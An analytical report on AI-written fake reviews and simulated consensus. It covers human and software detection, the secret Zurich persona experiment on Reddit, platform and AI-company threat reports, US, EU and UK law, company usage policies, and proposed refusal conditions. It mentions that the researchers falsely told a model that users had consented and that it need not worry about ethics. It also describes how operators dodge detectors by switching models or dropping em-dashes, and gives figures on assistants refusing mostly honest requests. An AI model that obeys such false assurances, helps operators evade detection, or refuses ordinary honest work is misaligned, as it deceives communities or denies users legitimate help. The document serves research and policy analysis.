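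Closed groups are even harder to study. A victim of investment fraud usually discovers the deception when the money is gone, and may then complain to the police or a regulator. Someone who grew suspicious and left the chat early has little reason to report it. The same is true of a resident who changed her mind about some flats and never found out that four of the neighbours in her group were fake.

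## Who can detect simulated agreement, and how reliably

Four observers might detect that some of the neighbours in a chat are fake, but each has only part of the evidence. The other residents can read the messages and ask questions. Detection software can examine the wording. The company that runs the chat has records of accounts and devices, and the company whose AI wrote the messages has the instructions that the developer typed.

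### Readers

For *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues asked 288 British adults to judge 50 reviews of home and kitchen products. Half were real Amazon reviews, and ChatGPT wrote the other half. Based on their study of real reviews, the researchers told ChatGPT to use slang, vary the length and include about five mistakes in every ten reviews.

Participants were right 50.8 percent of the time, about what guessing would give. They caught 35.8 percent of the fake reviews but also rejected 34.2 percent of the real ones, so a review that somebody called fake was hardly more likely to be fake than any other. Participants were overconfident, and those who were more confident or had more experience with AI were no more accurate.

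Many participants seem to have distrusted praise. The higher a review's star rating, the more likely they were to call it fake, whether or not it was. They therefore missed fake negative reviews more often than fake positive ones, which would help a business that wanted to attack a competitor.

The test was harder than real life in some ways. Participants saw one review at a time and knew nothing about the reviewer, while a resident can ask the new nurse which hospital she works at. It was easier in other ways, because participants knew that some of the reviews were fake and had only to find them. Ordinary shoppers are thinking about the product, and in the shopping experiment by Akesson and colleagues, many of them fell for reviews that described a face cream.

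People may detect fakes better in groups than alone. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) studies r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum where members post images, videos and sound clips and decide together whether they are real. Members have to explain their answers, so one person who spots a flaw can point it out to the rest. The Facebook group in Cardiff did much the same with Tomos Owen's profile picture. Text usually has fewer flaws of this kind. Working together also helps only if the other members are real, and in a fully seeded group chat they aren't.

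### AI personas on r/ChangeMyView

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI personas on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who changes their mind awards the successful reply a "delta".

According to the researchers' draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), language models wrote 16 possible replies to each post, and another model chose the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the reply, and one of the project's accounts posted it after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes. For some posts, a model first guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments.

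According to the draft, 17 to 18 percent of replies earned a delta in two versions of the experiment and 9 percent did in a third, compared with about 3 percent of human replies. These figures need some caution. The researchers excluded more than half of the 1,061 posts they had answered because those posts had since disappeared from the forum, and they later decided not to publish the results.

The draft also says that users "never raised concerns" that AI might have written the comments, although the personas gave them many reasons for doubt. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that 43 percent claimed a personal identity or experience. The personas included a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement. About 16 percent of the comments appealed to what some wider group believes or expects.

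The users' silence is weaker evidence than it looks, because some members may have had suspicions and kept them to themselves. One of the forum's rules seems to discourage voicing such suspicions, since the CMV Mod Team (2025) had to reassure members in *META*, its announcement of the experiment, that they could discuss the fake accounts without breaking that rule.

Reddit's spam filters shadowbanned 21 of the 34 accounts, hiding their posts without telling the account holders. This figure comes from the researchers, as reported by 404 Media and reposted by Administrata as *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*. It doesn't show what triggered the filters or how much each account had already posted. The other 13 accounts were still active when the moderators made their announcement, more than a month after the researchers had told them about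 the experiment.

The experiment is also better evidence about invented individuals than about invented agreement. The 1,532 comments were spread across 1,515 threads, so the personas almost never appeared together to support each other, and a reader who met one usually had a single comment to judge. Jaidka and Ahmed could compare all the comments with human arguments on the forum, and they found that the AI comments were more adversarial and relied more on outside sources than on personal experience.

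The experiment caused an ethical dispute that overshadowed its results. The researchers argued that people on the forum ask to have their views challenged, that telling them about the AI would have ruined the test, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. The moderators replied that nobody had agreed to psychological manipulation or to having a model profile them. They also complained that the researchers had switched to personalised arguments without consulting the ethics committee again. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the information scientist Casey Fiesler calls the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen".

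404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. The lead researcher later received a formal warning, but the university told the moderators that the project had produced important insights at minimal risk. The draft offers little support for the claim about risk because it counted deltas and reputation points, which don't measure distress.

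The moderators also said the experiment taught nobody anything new, since OpenAI had already tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum. The researchers have the better argument here, because a downloaded copy can't show whether people in a live discussion would notice the personas. But they didn't need a persona posing as a rape survivor to find that out. Researchers could recruit volunteers who agree beforehand that some of the accounts they meet may be fake, although those volunteers would probably be more alert than ordinary users.

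### Software that classifies text

Meng and colleagues tested seven chatbots on the same 50 reviews, and the chatbots did no better than people. Their accuracy ranged from 35.6 to 50 percent, and overall they detected about 9 percent of the fakes. Grok-3 classified every review as real. ChatGPT's o1 model, which had generated the fakes, detected one in 75 attempts. These were the leading models of early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

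Software built to detect AI-written text has an advantage over a general chatbot. It typically looks for statistical traces of how language models choose words. Meng and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which a specially trained model detected AI-written reviews well while people struggled. They also cite studies suggesting that detectors can fail on text from an unfamiliar model.

*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) found the same limit when it tested 223,775 Reddit comments for signs of AI writing. One of its two detectors, Fast-DetectGPT, could reliably recognise only GPT-4o's text in comments, so an operator could avoid detection by it by choosing a different model. Short comments are probably hard for any detector of this kind because they contain few word choices to measure.

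Operators can also remove the signs people look for. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a scam network that asked ChatGPT to leave out em-dashes, which many people online saw as a sign of AI writing.

Detectors can wrongly flag some groups of writers more often than others. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) tested an older detector on 59,947 Reddit posts and found that it flagged 1.9 percent of posts by people who were probably autistic and 1.5 percent of posts by other users. The gap is small, and some of the flagged posts may have been written by AI. If none were, the detector falsely flagged posts by the probably autistic users about a quarter more often than posts by the others.

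Even a perfect detector of AI text couldn't reliably identify fake reviews. It would miss those that Amazon sellers bought from real people and flag honest ones that an AI assistant had edited.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a site has one million reviews, of which 1 percent are fake. Its detector catches 90 percent of the fakes and wrongly flags 5 percent of the genuine reviews.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
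|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Genuine | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | 58,500 | 941,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 9,000 of the 58,500 flagged reviews, about 15 percent, are fake. Deleting every flagged review would remove more than five genuine reviews for every fake one. The detector catches most fakes and wrongly flags only a small share of genuine reviews, but genuine reviews outnumber fakes by 99 to 1, so that small share still exceeds the number of fakes caught.

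The same detector's flags are much more likely to be correct where fakes are common. If 14 percent of reviews were fake, as one study estimated for home, legal and medical services, about 75 percent of the flags would be correct. A site that doesn't know how many of its reviews are fake therefore can't know how far to trust its detector's flags.

When fakes are rare, reducing false alarms raises the share of correct flags more than catching the last few fakes does. Catching all 10,000 fakes would raise that share only from 15 to 17 percent. If the detector still caught 90 percent of fakes but wrongly flagged only one genuine review in 1,000, about 90 percent of its flags would be correct. At the rates Meng and colleagues found for human readers, only about 1 percent of the reviews they flagged would be fake, almost the same as if they had picked reviews at random.

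A site could also run a second check on the flagged reviews. If the second check had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, both would flag 8,100 fakes and 2,475 genuine reviews, so about 77 percent of the remaining flags would be correct. But two programs that both treat polished prose as a sign of a fake will often flag the same reviews, so the second adds little. A second check would be more useful if it used a different kind of evidence, such as the behaviour of the account that posted the review.

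### What platforms can infer from coordination

Platforms have records that their users never see. DiResta's *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* lists internet addresses, login patterns, device information and connections among accounts. If four supposed new neighbours, including a nurse and a bus driver, all log in from one phone, the platform has good reason to investigate, however natural their messages sound.

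Shared threads and close timing can also link accounts. Suppose a forum has 1,000 threads in a month and two accounts each comment in 50 of them. If they chose threads independently, they would share about 2.5 (50 × 50 ÷ 1,000). If they share 30, and one usually posts a few minutes after the other, the pattern is probably not a coincidence. The accounts may still belong to friends or fans of the same team, so a fair test would compare them with other people who follow the same subjects.

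Shared content is the easiest signal to find. OpenAI's October 2025 report describes "Nine—emdash Line", an operation probably run from China that attacked the Philippine president and Hong Kong's pro-democracy movement. Its accounts reused hashtags, images and videos from earlier campaigns, and many had stock photos or default usernames. Often only its own accounts replied to its posts.

*Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2024) identified an early botnet of 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT, after some of them accidentally posted the chatbot's refusals. Text classifiers couldn't distinguish these accounts from human ones, but their coordination did, because they formed a dense cluster that replied to and reposted one another.

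Shared content is a weaker sign of coordination when language models write the posts, because personas with different voices can make the same argument without copying each other's words. Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *IO Factory*, call this "semantic coordination without text reuse". They argue that nobody can reliably identify such a campaign from one post or one account, because the evidence is in the behavior of many accounts over time.

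IO Factory is a simulated social network whose users are all language models. In the main runs, 1,000 operators tried to influence 10,000 civilians, and the researchers compared the results with runs that had no operators. About half of the civilians interacted with an operator. Average beliefs moved towards the operators' goal by 0.13 to 0.34 points on a ten-point scale. Olejnik and colleagues warn that these figures don't estimate the effect on real people.

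The simulation is useful for studying detection mainly because it records which accounts are fake. Researchers could use these records to measure what share of the fakes a detector misses, which they can't do on a real network because nobody has a complete list. The main results concern exposure and beliefs, not detection.

To hide the other signals, an operator who varies the text also needs separate devices and connections, plausible histories and irregular posting times, all of which take money or effort. Fake agreement is also exposed because it only works if people see the personas agreeing. The Zurich accounts left few traces of coordination partly because they stayed out of each other's threads, which also meant they couldn't create an impression of consensus. The developer's four residents, by contrast, have to support the same plan in the same chat.

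Real neighbours also discuss the same plan in the same chat at the same time. Four members and a few dozen messages are too few for a statistical test of timing. If the app encrypts its messages, the company can't read them and has to rely on phone numbers, devices and join dates.

Coordination isn't proof of deception, since members of a campaign group may all post on the same evening because the group asked them to in its newsletter. Deception can also happen without fake accounts. Olejnik and colleagues discuss "cyborg propaganda", in which real people post AI-written messages supplied by a campaign, so a platform won't detect it by searching for fake people.

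Outsiders can seldom check how well platforms detect simulated agreement. In August 2026, X said it had identified about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, about 200 of which had posted about American AI and energy policy. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether X would suspend or delete the accounts, although people have described this as a removal. DiResta points out that X didn't disclose how much attention the 200 accounts had received or what the rest were doing.

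Platforms used to share more data with outside researchers. In October 2022, Twitter, as X was then called, gave researchers, including DiResta's team, the posts of six networks that had targeted the American midterm elections. The researchers counted 705,864 tweets and found that 84 percent had no likes. They could also test the company's claims about who was responsible. Without similar data on the 200,000 accounts, nobody outside X can estimate how many belong to real people, though even 1 percent would mean that X has wrongly accused 2,000 users.

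Some platforms are trying to verify that users are human instead of judging what they write. After the Zurich experiment, Reddit said it was increasing its efforts to do this, according to Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025). Such checks would make large networks more expensive to run. They would be less effective against one person with four phones, or against the Zurich team, whose members reviewed every comment themselves.

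### What an AI company can see

An AI company can see a fake persona before anyone else does, but a single request is often ambiguous. The users behind "Nine—emdash Line" asked ChatGPT for lists of common Tibetan names. A novelist or a parent naming a baby might ask for the same thing. OpenAI had previously seen similar requests from people naming fake accounts.

OpenAI says that much of the harmful activity it finds falls into a "gray zone" of requests that can be innocent or part of an abuse depending on the context, such as translating text, modifying code or building a website. The company therefore looks for patterns in users' activity over time instead of relying on isolated exchanges.

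In one case from the same operation, a user posted a comment on X attacking two Hong Kong activists, then had ChatGPT write a reply praising them and posted it from a second account. People on X saw what looked like two strangers arguing, but OpenAI could connect the reply to the person who had written the attack. OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) describes a simpler giveaway, in which operators posing as Americans wrote their instructions in Chinese. Nobody could have known this from the finished posts.

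Some invented numbers show how much a pattern can add. Suppose that 1 in 100 users who ask for a message from a made-up resident plan to pass it off as real. After one such request, the chance that a user is a deceiver is 1 percent. The user then asks for twenty more residents who all support the same development. If half of deceivers do this and only 5 percent of other users do, the chance rises to about 9 percent. Next, the user pastes in messages from a real group chat and asks for replies in the residents' voices. If 40 percent of deceivers do that and only 1 percent of other users do, the chance rises to about 80 percent. (The calculation treats the clues as independent, and real ones would overlap somewhat.)

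The model has this history only if it is all in one conversation or the product keeps a memory of earlier ones. An operator can start a new conversation for each persona. The company can still link the conversations through the account, but that means examining conversations users may consider private, including those of the many users who have done nothing wrong.

Each AI company may also see only part of the pattern. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators may use different AI models at different stages of their work. The Zurich researchers used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Closing an operator's AI account also doesn't remove the personas from social media. A Philippine news site found part of the "Nine—emdash Line" network still posting on X after OpenAI had banned its operators.

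Operators can also lie to the model. When the Zurich researchers used a model to profile Reddit users, they told it that the users had given informed consent, so it should "not worry about ethical implications or privacy concerns". The users hadn't consented. An ethics committee could have asked to see the consent forms, but the model had only the researchers' word.

### What weak detection means for refusal

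An assistant achieves more by declining to write fakes when they are harder to catch after publication. If a review site catches 90 percent of fakes, refusing to write ten keeps one from reaching shoppers, compared with nine if the site catches 10 percent. This assumes that the seller doesn't get the reviews somewhere else.

But an assistant that declines suspicious-looking requests is also a detector, and it has the same problem when fakes are rare. Suppose 1 percent of requests for invented customers or neighbours are deceptive, and the assistant declines 90 percent of those and 5 percent of the rest. About 85 percent of the requests it declined would then come from web designers, novelists and other people with honest purposes.

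AI models can refuse far more accurately when users reveal what they intend to do. A developer who asks for four fake residents to join a real chat tells the assistant something that the neighbours, a text classifier and the chat company would all struggle to discover. The threat reports show that some operators do reveal such intentions. A more careful developer would hide them by asking for four character sketches and, a day later, for some sample messages about a building plan.

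The AI company might eventually recognise that pattern across the account, with much better evidence than the assistant had in either conversation. But by the time the account looked suspicious enough to ban, the nurse and the bus driver might already have joined the chat.

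## What laws and company rules forbid

A seller who posts reviews by invented customers breaks the law in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom. There may be no law against a developer adding invented neighbours to a residents' chat, but several AI companies forbid customers to use their models for this.

### The American rule on fake reviews

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, published its *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) in August, and the rule took effect that October. It forbids businesses to write, create or sell a review or testimonial that materially misrepresents whether the reviewer exists, whether they used the product, or their experience with it. Praise from an invented customer therefore breaks the rule even if the product is excellent, which resembles Warren's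 reasoning in the shaving-cream case.

The rule also forbids paying for reviews on condition that they are positive, as the Amazon sellers in the Facebook groups did. Disclosing the payment doesn't make this lawful. Managers who review their own company must reveal the connection. The rule also bans selling or buying fake followers, likes or views that exaggerate someone's influence for a commercial purpose.

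A business that buys reviews is liable if it knew, or should have known, that they were fake. FTC staff guidance lists warning signs, such as reviews that arrive too soon after purchase or describe the wrong product. The rule covers advertising agencies and review brokers as well as sellers, but ordinary consumers aren't liable for what they write, even if they accept money for a five-star review. A shop that merely hosts other people's reviews isn't liable either and has no duty to investigate them.

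Courts can penalize knowing violations, by up to $53,088 each according to the FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025). If a court counted each of the forty reviews as a separate violation, the maximum would be about $2.1 million.

The FTC's rule treats AI-written reviews like any others. The test is whether the customer and the experience are real, so honest reviews written with AI are allowed. The FTC did warn, in a footnote quoted by the law firm ZwillGen, that AI tools help people produce realistic fakes "quickly and cheaply". The rule doesn't cover insincere opinions, so a real customer may say she likes a kettle she hates. But a business that knows her kettle never boiled quickly may not publish her claim that it does.

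Enforcement began slowly, with the FTC sending warning letters to ten companies in December 2025, fourteen months after the rule took effect. Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* describes a lawsuit that the Justice Department and the Illinois attorney general filed in May 2026 against Premium Home Service. The company allegedly posed as a local repair business although it employed no technicians. According to the complaint, its owners, employees and their relatives posted five-star ratings, and the company used photographs of real people to make its reviews look authentic. The FTC also settled a case under the rule with TruHeight, which sells supplements meant to make children taller.

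In October 2026 the FTC (2026) sued the operators of an alleged government impersonation scheme, partly over fake reviews. A month later, Newsroom America reported that the clothing retailer SHEIN would pay $100 million to settle claims including that it had suppressed negative reviews.

### European and British law

Since May 2022, EU law has forbidden traders from submitting or commissioning false consumer reviews or endorsements to promote products. This is on a list of practices that the law always treats as unfair, so authorities don't have to prove that a fake review changed anyone's decision. The UK introduced a similar ban in April 2025, under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. The three systems differ more in how they treat review sites and the suppliers of tools.

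| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses that write or commission fakes | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Sites that publish reviews | No general duty to check | Must take reasonable steps to check if they say reviewers are real customers | Must take reasonable steps to keep fakes out |
| Suppliers of tools | Liable if they know, or have reason to know, of the deception | No separate ban on the list | Must not offer traders services that facilitate fake reviews |

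A program sold to British shops as a fake-review generator would clearly break the UK ban on facilitation. The ban may not cover a general assistant that writes a fake review on request. The FTC faced a similar question in 2024, when it brought a case against a small company called Rytr.

### The Rytr case

Rytr sold an AI writing service with 43 templates for things like emails, song lyrics and job descriptions. Users of the "Testimonial & Review" template entered a product name or keywords, a tone and a language, and got up to three versions of a customer review. Subscribers paying $29 a month could generate unlimited reviews.

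In September 2024, the FTC accused Rytr of violating Section 5 of the FTC Act, the general American ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC's rule on reviews was not yet in force. According to the complaint, Rytr's tool added specific details that users had not supplied, so the reviews would almost certainly be false if anyone posted them. The complaint also said that 114 subscribers had each generated more than 1,000 reviews, and 24 had each generated more than 10,000.

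The FTC relied on two legal theories. One was that a company is responsible for deception if it gives others the means to deceive the public. The other was that the tool was unfair because it was likely to cause substantial harm and had almost no legitimate use. Rytr settled, and the final order in December 2024 banned it for 20 years from selling any service that generates reviews or testimonials, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*.

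The commissioners had voted three to two, along party lines, to bring the case. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, traced the first theory to a 1922 Supreme Court decision about a manufacturer that sold shops clothing falsely labelled as wool. The shops knew the labels were false but their customers didn't, and the Court held the manufacturer responsible. Courts later applied the same reasoning to products with no honest use, such as boards made for illegal lotteries, and to suppliers who wrote false sales material for others to repeat.

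Ferguson argued that Rytr's tool was different because a customer could use it to draft an honest review. If the possibility of misuse were enough for liability, he argued, the makers of pencils, printers and billboards would be liable too. But he accepted that the supplier of a tool with honest uses is liable if it knows, or has reason to know, that a particular customer will use it to deceive. His example was a clockmaker that licensed its trademark to a firm it knew was misleading buyers.

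*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024) focused on the lack of proven harm. Holyoak argued that the FTC had not identified a single posted review written with Rytr. She said the agency had treated drafts as finished reviews, although a tool designed for careless posting would hardly need to offer three versions. She added that even an inaccurate draft can be useful. For example, a made-up sentence about shedding might remind a dog shampoo reviewer that her own dog had been shedding more.

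Ferguson later became chairman, and in December 2025 the FTC dropped the ban. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* adopted the dissenters' reasoning and cited President Trump's AI Action Plan, which directed the agency to review past orders that unduly burden AI innovation. The agency announced the decision on the same day as its ten warning letters, according to DLA Piper's *FTC issues consumer review warning letters and vacates AI consent order* (2025). Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement with AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* interprets the two announcements as a shift from pursuing the tools to pursuing the people who publish fake reviews.

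No court ruled on either theory. Holyoak had complained that the FTC was using a settlement to advance claims that judges would probably reject, and the reversal also avoided court because Rytr agreed to it. The case therefore shows the views of the present commissioners, and future ones could disagree.

The dissenters were right that a drafting tool isn't deceptive in itself, but their argument is weaker for the heaviest users. Even if every review came in three versions, 10,000 drafts would amount to more than 3,300 reviews, and the figures came from Rytr's own records. The FTC objected in 2025 that the complaint never connected those drafts to any actual deception. That criticism is fair, but numbers this high still seem a good reason to ask a customer what the reviews are for.

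Users may tell an AI assistant much more about their plans than Rytr's form collected. If a company counts as knowing what a customer tells its model, it would be easier to hold responsible under Ferguson's test than Rytr was. Neither the dissents nor the order addresses whether a company counts as knowing this. Section 5 also applies only to commerce, so it may not cover the developer's chat.

### Why political astroturfing is harder to cover

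The FTC's rule covers reviews and testimonials about products, services and businesses. If the invented nurse said she rented a flat in one of the developer's other buildings and loved it, her message might count as a testimonial. If she said only that she supported the planning application, it probably wouldn't. The rule's ban on buying fake followers wouldn't apply to a politician who bought them to look popular with voters, because that has no obvious commercial purpose.

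Legislators have reason to be cautious about banning political astroturfing, because a broad ban could also cover ordinary anonymous campaigning. In 1988 an Ohio woman named Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax. Some were signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers", although she had written them herself. Ohio fined her $100 for leaving out her name, but in 1995 the Supreme Court ruled in her favour, partly because anonymity protects people with unpopular views. The Court also said that the state could punish fraud directly. Four invented residents with jobs and life stories go well beyond an unsigned leaflet, but it would be difficult to write a law that banned them without also banning leaflets like hers.

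Narrower laws cover parts of the problem. Since October 2025, for example, EU rules have required political advertisements, including some that aim to influence legislation, to identify their sponsors. A message about one planning application is at best a borderline case of political advertising.

The EU's AI Act also contains disclosure duties, which it scheduled to apply from August 2, 2026. Providers must make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system, unless it is obvious, and must mark generated text and images in a form that software can detect. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market more time to add the marks. Organisations that publish AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

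The developer could try to rely on that exception by approving every message, although a company that attributes its messages to four invented people is hardly taking responsibility for them. More importantly, the disclosure duties concern whether AI produced the words. A label saying "written with AI" under the nurse's message would not tell readers that she doesn't exist. If an employee of the developer wrote the same message by hand, these duties would not apply at all.

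### Anthropic's policy

A company's usage policy, its rules on what customers may do with its models, can forbid more than the law does. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids creating fake personas, accounts or organisations to mislead people about who is behind a message, whether they are dealing with a human, or "how widely a view is held". Its examples include sockpuppets, astroturfing and fake reviews. The ban applies equally to consumer products and elections, and it covers the developer's four residents even if everything they say about the flats is true.

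The new version is dated November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, an automated record of policy changes. Another ConductAtlas record shows that Anthropic previously covered such campaigns in a section on influence operations and electoral integrity. The wording about how widely a view is held was therefore probably new in November, but the rules already banned much of the conduct it describes.

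The 2023 version of Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* banned "deceptive or misleading comments or reviews" and coordinated inauthentic behaviour, the industry's term for accounts that secretly work together. It also prohibited businesses from using Claude for any political advocacy or lobbying, so the developer could not have used Claude to write even an honest letter asking councillors to approve the flats.

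Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) explains that the blanket ban had hindered policy research, civic education and political writing. From September 2025, the company instead banned political uses that were deceptive, disrupted democratic processes or targeted voters. It now allowed the honest letter but still forbade one from an invented resident.

The November 2026 policy also bans several activities that don't require a fake neighbour or customer. Users may not hide who sponsors content meant to influence the public or officials, or distribute it through outlets that only appear to be independent, as the French agency did with its 70 news sites. They may not plant such material for search engines or other AI systems to find. They also may not build tools for these campaigns or sell the campaigns as a service. High Five's operators used ChatGPT, but writing their sales pitches with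 Claude would have broken this last rule.

Anthropic has separate guidance for agents, which are AI systems that can act on websites and accounts as well as write text. *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* prohibits using agents to manipulate online polls, generate artificial likes or comments, or run multiple accounts to avoid detection. It lists these under "scaled abuse", but neither this guidance nor the main policy sets a minimum number of accounts.

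The ban on fake personas applies only when the purpose is to mislead, so novelists and web designers can still invent people. But a model can't always tell the purpose from a request. Companies explain how the model itself should respond in behaviour documents, which are separate from these rules for customers.

### Other companies' rules

OpenAI divides up the same conduct differently. Its usage policies of October 2025 prohibit deceit, spam and impersonation, and separately prohibit political campaigning and lobbying. According to ConductAtlas's summary, OpenAI's rules also cover astroturfing and fake social media profiles. Because the ban on lobbying depends on the subject, it could apply to the developer's honest letter as well as to its fake residents.

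Google's December 2024 policy on generative AI prohibits fraud and other deception, including misleading people by claiming that a human alone created AI-generated content. It doesn't mention fake reviews by name, but the acceptable use policy for Meta's Llama models explicitly prohibits them, along with other false online engagement.

The licence that the Chinese company DeepSeek attached to its V3 model in December 2024 was much narrower. It prohibited spreading verifiably false information "with the purpose of harming others", so it might not cover simulating four cheerful supporters of a building. A month later, DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence, a standard software licence that places no restrictions on how people use the model.

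| Rule | What it mainly turns on | The four invented residents |
|---|---|---|
| FTC rule on reviews | False claims about customers and their experience | Probably outside it |
| EU AI Act disclosure duties | Whether AI produced the content | Partly covered at most |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Hidden origin, false popularity or hidden sponsorship | Covered explicitly |
| Anthropic, guidance for agents | Scale, multiple accounts and artificial engagement | Covered if an agent runs the accounts to avoid detection |
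| OpenAI, October 2025 | Deceit, and political subject matter | Covered in general terms |
| Google, December 2024 | Deception, including about human authorship | Covered in general terms |
| Meta, Llama models | Deception and false engagement | Covered in general terms |
| DeepSeek, V3 licence | Falsehood intended to harm | Probably outside it |

A campaign can mislead people about public opinion without inventing anybody. The developer could collect messages from all six real residents in the chat and show councillors only the two in favour. That would exaggerate residents' support for the flats, but Anthropic's clause about popularity covers only fake personas and impersonation, so Anthropic would have to rely on its broader ban on misleading information.

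The Flock campaign in Knoxville is harder to classify, because real residents sent the emails. A rule against hidden sponsorship would apply if the organisers had concealed Flock's involvement, but it wouldn't cover the email-drafting tool's refusal to help people who opposed the cameras. A company could require such a tool to help both sides equally, but that rule would also stop an ordinary campaign group from offering template letters only to its supporters.

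## How an assistant should decide which requests to refuse

Anthropic forbids customers from misleading people about how widely a view is held, but its model often has to judge from a single request whether a customer is about to do so. It needs a refusal boundary, a rule that separates requests it should decline from similar ones it should help with. The assistant can't simply refuse to invent people, because then it couldn't help with novels. Nor is it enough to refuse only false statements about the flats, because everything the developer's four invented residents would say about the building in the neighbourhood chat is true.

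### Four conditions

A better rule is to decline to produce material, or to carry out an activity, when all of the following are true:

1. The audience will not know where it really came from.
2. It appears to come from people other than the person who asked for it.
3. The number of those people, or their independence, is meant to count as evidence of what peers think or do.
4. No such people have said or done it.

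This rule combines existing ideas, and no company or regulator has adopted it in this form. One idea, from the shaving-cream case, is that a true claim doesn't excuse fake evidence for it. Another is that four messages from one author count as at most one independent opinion.

Without the condition about hidden origin, the rule would also forbid openly labelled simulations. A councillor who reads a report headed "simulated residents" can judge how much weight the simulation deserves. But the label has to reach the final audience, because the neighbours can still be misled even if the developer knows that the nurse is invented.

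The material must also appear to come from someone other than the person requesting it, because otherwise the rule would forbid ghostwriting. When a chief executive reads out a speech that an assistant drafted, her staff may not know about the assistant, but they correctly believe they are hearing her views.

The condition about evidence distinguishes fake peers from other fakes, such as an invented police officer in a scam or a forged doctor's letter, which rely on authority. An assistant should decline to help with those too, under its rules on fraud and impersonation, so a request that doesn't meet all four conditions may still be unacceptable. One invented customer is enough to meet this condition, because her praise is evidence only if she is independent of the seller. The rule therefore sets no minimum number, although the purpose is easier to see in a request for forty customers.

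Finally, real people may have said what the material reports. Suppose a charity interviews 40 tenants and asks an assistant to shorten their answers and remove their names. Readers can't trace the tenants, and their number is meant to persuade, but the tenants are real and gave those answers. A refusal rule that didn't exempt real statements would also block anonymised surveys and petitions.

All four conditions concern how people will use the material. The same forty reviews can meet the conditions on a live website but not in a designer's mock-up, so the assistant always has to predict the use.

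### Pairs of similar requests

| Decline | Help | What makes the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Ten reviews by invented café customers | One customer's review of her own meal | The customer exists and ate there |
| Personas to post in a public forum | A labelled synthetic focus group | Readers know the speakers are simulated |
| Four invented neighbours for the chat | A template letter for residents to edit and sign | Real people adopt the words as their own |
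| Testimonials for a live website | Labelled placeholder text | Nobody will mistake it for a customer's opinion |

An assistant can make a customer's honest review partly fake by adding details, as Rytr's tool allegedly did. If she writes in her notes that the soup was hot and the waiter was kind, the assistant shouldn't add that he remembered her name. It can ask what else she liked, or leave the review short.

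The synthetic focus group is honest only if its results stay labeled as simulated. People copy charts out of reports, so the assistant should put "simulated responses" in the title of each chart as well as on the first page. It should also avoid sentences such as "62 percent of residents approve", which are easy to quote without explaining that the residents were simulated.

A template letter is acceptable because each resident decides whether to send it. The assistant can leave space for residents to add their own reasons and omit claims that are true of only some of them, such as "I have lived here for ten years".

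Placeholder text can end up on a live page by mistake. A web designer mainly needs text of the right length, so the assistant can write "Customer name, town: two sentences about delivery go here" and repeat it at different lengths. If she needs realistic wording to show a client, the assistant can put "sample" in the name field. Either version would look wrong on a finished website, so somebody would probably remove it.

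### Harder cases

A researcher training software to catch fake reviews needs thousands of convincing fakes. Only her team and the software will read them, so they deceive nobody. But a seller could post the same reviews as real ones. The assistant can reduce this risk by writing about invented brands and marking every row as synthetic, which the researcher would want anyway because the software learns from labeled examples. She would also want both complaints and praise, spread over many products, so a request for two hundred five-star reviews of one named café would suit advertising better than training.

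Fiction is usually an easy case, because readers know that a novelist has made up the quarrelling neighbours. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, includes a similar example. A user asks for made-up government statistics for a satirical article, and the model supplies them. OpenAI reasons that this isn't lying if the user has no reasonable expectation of truth. For simulated social proof, however, the eventual reader's expectation is the one that matters, because the developer who makes the request already knows that the nurse isn't real.

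An assistant can write fake reviews for a novelist whose plot concerns a restaurant ruined by them, preferably for an invented restaurant. Some novels use real places, so a real name alone is weak evidence that the reviews aren't for a novel. But if she asks for ten reviews of a restaurant that is open for business, each with a star rating and a username, and with no surrounding story, the request no longer looks much like fiction.

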